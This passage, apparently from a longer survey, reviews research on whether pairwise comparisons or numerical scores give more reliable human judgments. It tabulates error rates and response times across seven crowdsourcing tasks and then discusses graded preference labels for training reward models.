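Scores contain the missing information only if people can give them reliably. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. For each task, some workers, chosen at random, estimated a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons to see which group made more errors.

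| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
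| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The tagline and search tasks have no correct answers, so their errors measure how often workers disagreed.)

Comparing was more accurate than scoring on every task, and by a wide margin for circles and distances. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, explains that the two kinds of answer have different errors, so scores can contain less information than comparisons even though any two scores can be turned into a comparison.

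The saving in time is smaller than it looks, because workers who saw pairs gave about half as many answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses the data, reports 500 responses to the tagline task after pairing the scores, or five per worker for ten taglines. Each tagline comparison therefore took about 50 seconds, against 34 for a score. Per answer, comparing was much faster than scoring only for spelling mistakes and distances.

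More accurate comparisons can also lead to better numerical estimates. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the true values using answers from five workers who compared items and five who scored them. They rescaled all the estimates to run from −1 to 1, then measured the average squared error. Comparisons gave a much lower error for distances, 0.168 against 0.330, and a slightly lower one for piano notes, 0.444 against 0.508. For spelling mistakes, scores did slightly better, with 0.350 against 0.358. In their mathematical model, the error of both methods falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers, so which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of answers. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise on a few items with known values before choosing.

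This is a good reason to prefer comparisons when all the items belong on one scale. It doesn't answer Zhao and colleagues, because Shah and colleagues estimated sizes from the pattern of people's mistakes, assuming a particular form of noise. Their comparisons also linked all the items in a task, whereas comparisons between answers to one query don't link that query to any other.

A designer can also ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these graded labels and reports that the models predict the strength of a new preference to within one grade about 85 per cent of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead measures strength by how much four annotators agree. With about 30 per cent fewer pairs, its reward model matched the final accuracy of one trained on plain comparisons. Annotators' response times were not a useful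 signal. A learner still can't tell from grades how many slight preferences add up to a clear one. Agreement can also mislead because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, everyone can agree about a trivial mistake.

A designer does not need a score for every answer, either. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with a number of scores proportional only to log²|S| and keeps distortion below a constant, however many strategies there are. The scores could flag especially bad answers or record how much one answer improves on another. They would still have to measure real utility, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect such scores.
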